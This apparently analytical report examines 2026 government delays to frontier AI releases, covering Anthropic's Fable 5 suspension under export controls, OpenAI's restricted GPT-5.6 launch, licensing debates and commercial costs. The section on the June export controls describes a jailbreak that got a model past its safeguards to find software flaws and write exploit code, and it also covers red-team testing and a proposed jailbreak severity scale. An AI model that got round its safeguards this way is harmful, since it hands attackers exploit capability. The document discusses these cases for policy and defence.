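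David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who had reportedly objected to the draft, called the change "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying releases (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*). His claim is plausible if the review runs alongside the developer's own tests. If a developer tests a finished model for 45 days before giving it to partners, a 30-day review that starts at the same time adds no delay, while a 90-day review adds 45 days.

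The cut probably hurt defenders less than the example's drop from 42% to 9% implies, because it shortened the government's time with the model but not the partners'. A developer could accept the shorter review and still give suppliers 90 days before the public release.

### The June export controls

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The letter imposing them arrived on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

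The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which is also a Glasswing partner. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Several weaker models, including the open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration.

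If those tests are right, the suspension kept very little from attackers. But the tests are one side's evidence, and officials may have known things they didn't publish. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) reports that Sacks said the company had "refused to fix" the problem, which he called "easily resolved". It also mentions reported suspicions that Chinese developers were copying the models' abilities by training on their answers.

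Voluntary testing had not prevented the order. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic had also warned that some narrower jailbreaks were inevitable.

The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It kept Fable 5 blocked for longer, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign that officials were still wary of making the technology widely available. Restoring Mythos 5 first, even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, makes sense if the government trusted checks on users more than classifiers.

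Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had acted after Anthropic agreed to three things, as reported by Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

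- detecting and dealing with security risks proactively;
- cooperating with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- reporting malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It promised officials early access to test its most advanced models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand. It said it would quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and misuse, share its threat reports before publishing them, and take part in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. It also promised to provide dedicated teams and "a significant compute allocation" for joint research, and to work on a shared industry standard.

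These promises have no amounts or dates, and only the clearinghouse offers utilities anything directly. Unlike the year's public pledges, they come with a penalty, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. He could also reimpose them if circumstances changed, so keeping the promises doesn't guarantee that the models stay available.

In a narrow sense, the commitments brought deployment sooner, because they helped end a suspension. On 18 June, FutureSearch forecast that deployment would most likely resume around 22 July, three weeks later than it did. But Anthropic needed to make the commitments only because the government had stopped deployment.

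### GPT-5.6's two weeks

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to limit the launch. On 26 June it released the model to a small group instead of the public. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group had around 20 partners and that the government approved each one. OpenAI's post says only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

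OpenAI complied but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users, including cyber defenders. It had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell below its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete exploit on its own. OpenAI also gave uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, so some of the caution was its own.

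OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it further. OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, whose technical abilities he called "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). The 13 days may therefore have improved the model or its safeguards. Without a public list of the changes, outsiders can't judge whether they justified the delay, or whether OpenAI could have made them during the month before.

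### What caused each delay

| Dates in 2026 | Who had to wait | How long | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April to 9 June | The public, for a model of Mythos Preview's class | About two months | Missing safeguards |
| 12 to 26 June | Approved US organisations, for Mythos 5 | 14 days | Government order |
| 12 June to 1 July | Everyone, for Fable 5 | 19 days | Government order |
| 26 June to 9 July | The public, for GPT-5.6 | 13 days | Government request |

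None of these delays came from a promise to defenders. The first would have happened without Glasswing, and neither the order nor the request was part of a company's commitment.

The causes are harder to separate in the case of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's early previews gave officials the chance to ask for a limited launch. A company that showed the government nothing might have launched on time, but it would have risked a surprise order afterwards. If VandeHei is right that the NSA sometimes slows models down, some delays may never have become public.

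### Is it licensing in practice?

The loudest objection to the May draft of the order was that it would slow American developers in the race with China. Some people also feared that voluntary review could become a licensing system, a worry that Lawfare, a legal publication, considered more legally significant. The signed order addresses that worry directly by disclaiming any mandatory licence.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that licensing came about anyway. In its account, no single step created it, but OpenAI agreed to limit its launch after seeing what had happened to its competitor. Altman announced the limited launch as "bad news". In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 "the green light". The Center treats that as the moment when government approval became formal practice.

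A White House official rejected the description, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing is voluntary.

The official is right about the order, and OpenAI had no legal duty to agree. But for 18 days Anthropic was under a literal licence requirement, imposed through export law. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* notes that the legal basis for controlling remote access to an application this way had never been tested. That precedent was two weeks old when OpenAI limited its launch, so "licensing in practice" seems a fair description of June and early July. It is harder to say how far that description applies to later models, because the rules are secret.

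Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the launch. Anthropic had none of the published criteria, deadlines or ways to appeal that come with an ordinary licence. The Center for American Progress warns that secret, discretionary control would let a president hold back one company's model while a favoured competitor released its own, though it doesn't claim this has happened.

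### Would a predictable process be cheaper?

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for more formal rules after their June experiences. OpenAI wanted a repeatable process for future releases. Anthropic went further, wanting Congress to give the government power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release anything. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a Politico report that some others in the industry even longed for Biden-style regulation.

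A predictable process could still cause more delay in total. If a developer releases six models a year and a mandatory review delays each one by five days, the delays add up to 30 days a year, compared with 19 for one shutdown like Fable 5's. The predictable process would then be less harmful only if a day of surprise shutdown does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a day of planned waiting.

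Suddenly withdrawing a model probably disrupts customers more than delaying its launch. Customers can keep using the old model if a launch slips by a week, but a power company that has just started using a new model to sort security alarms has to find a replacement over the weekend if that model is withdrawn on a Friday evening. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to plan for such withdrawals, perhaps by using open models that they control or by avoiding the newest ones. That is reasonable advice for an infrastructure operator, but defenders who follow it would adopt the best tools later.

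One modest way to make intervention more predictable is to agree on how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

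By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. But Anthropic also said the method, as officials first described it, amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anybody could think of that, so it might score high on the fourth criterion. Developers and officials would still have to agree on how much each criterion counts. They should do that before the next report arrives, and people who don't sell models should have a say.

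A law could settle who decides whether to restrict a model. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch do so temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. If officials had to state their evidence within days, a company could fix a real problem sooner or challenge a mistaken restriction.

### What the delays cost

Anthropic warns in its prospectus, which Reuters saw, that actions like the June controls could cause "significant reputational harm". *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the report on the prospectus carried by Business Standard, includes no company figure for what the suspension cost. Anthropic also warns of possible "material revenue losses", but that warning follows a description of an earlier dispute, in which the president told federal agencies to stop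 using its models.

The nearest thing to an estimate is a forecast. FutureSearch updated its financial model of Anthropic while the models were still off, and compared the result with its earlier version:

| Forecast | Before the suspension | During it |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance of a share sale before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |
| Low-end estimate of market value after the sale | $750 billion | $627 billion |

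After the controls ended, the low-end estimate recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected. This suggests that the suspension did the company little lasting financial damage, although the estimates are one forecaster's judgements and the share price depends on many other factors.

Fable 5's prices support the same conclusion. A customer who had planned to spend $10,000 on Fable 5 and moved the same work to Opus 4.8 would have paid about $5,000, so Anthropic would have kept about half the revenue. It might have kept more, because a weaker model can need more attempts. Many subscribers were due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, so Anthropic lost little revenue in the first ten days from their not using it.

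OpenAI's loss is even harder to estimate. The limited launch lasted thirteen days, roughly a sixth of the time that GPT-5.6 was the company's newest major model before it announced GPT-6 Astra in September.

The effects on everyone else are unmeasured. There is no good count of the flaws defenders would have fixed with Fable 5 in those 19 days, or of the attacks its absence prevented. Developers could help measure these effects by recording how many flaws their partners fix in the weeks before and after a general release.

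### Who gains on whom

Early access can be a commercial advantage as well as a defensive one. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the order's "trusted partners" could become a favoured group that always gets the strongest models first. A small firm that sells monitoring to rural utilities would be competing with large security companies that had already spent months adapting their products to those models. A developer could reduce this problem by reserving early-access places for small suppliers.

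The same firm advises developers to examine the confidentiality terms before they hand over a model. An unreleased model reveals what a company can do and when it plans to launch, which would be useful to competitors. If a company shares reports of flaws, a court might later order it to produce them in a lawsuit. These are lawyers' warnings about what could happen, and neither of the June episodes involved a known leak of trade secrets.

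Working with the government also favours developers that can spare the staff. Anthropic doubled its safeguards team, is setting up round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports, and has promised the government staff and computing power. A company with 50 employees could not match that. For now this affects few small developers, because the order's framework covers only models that are very good at hacking. A government could keep that number low by doing most of the testing itself and limiting what it asks of first-time applicants.

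Competitors didn't wait for OpenAI. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the week that GPT-5.6 finally launched. Foreign customers also had a new reason to consider other suppliers, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch", Sobhan reports.

If open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking, as AISI estimated, a 30-day delay in release uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the time a developer has to sell its model before an open-weight one matches it. The developer's technical lead needn't shrink by as much, because its researchers can work on the next model in the meantime. The delay may even protect that lead for a while, because rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.
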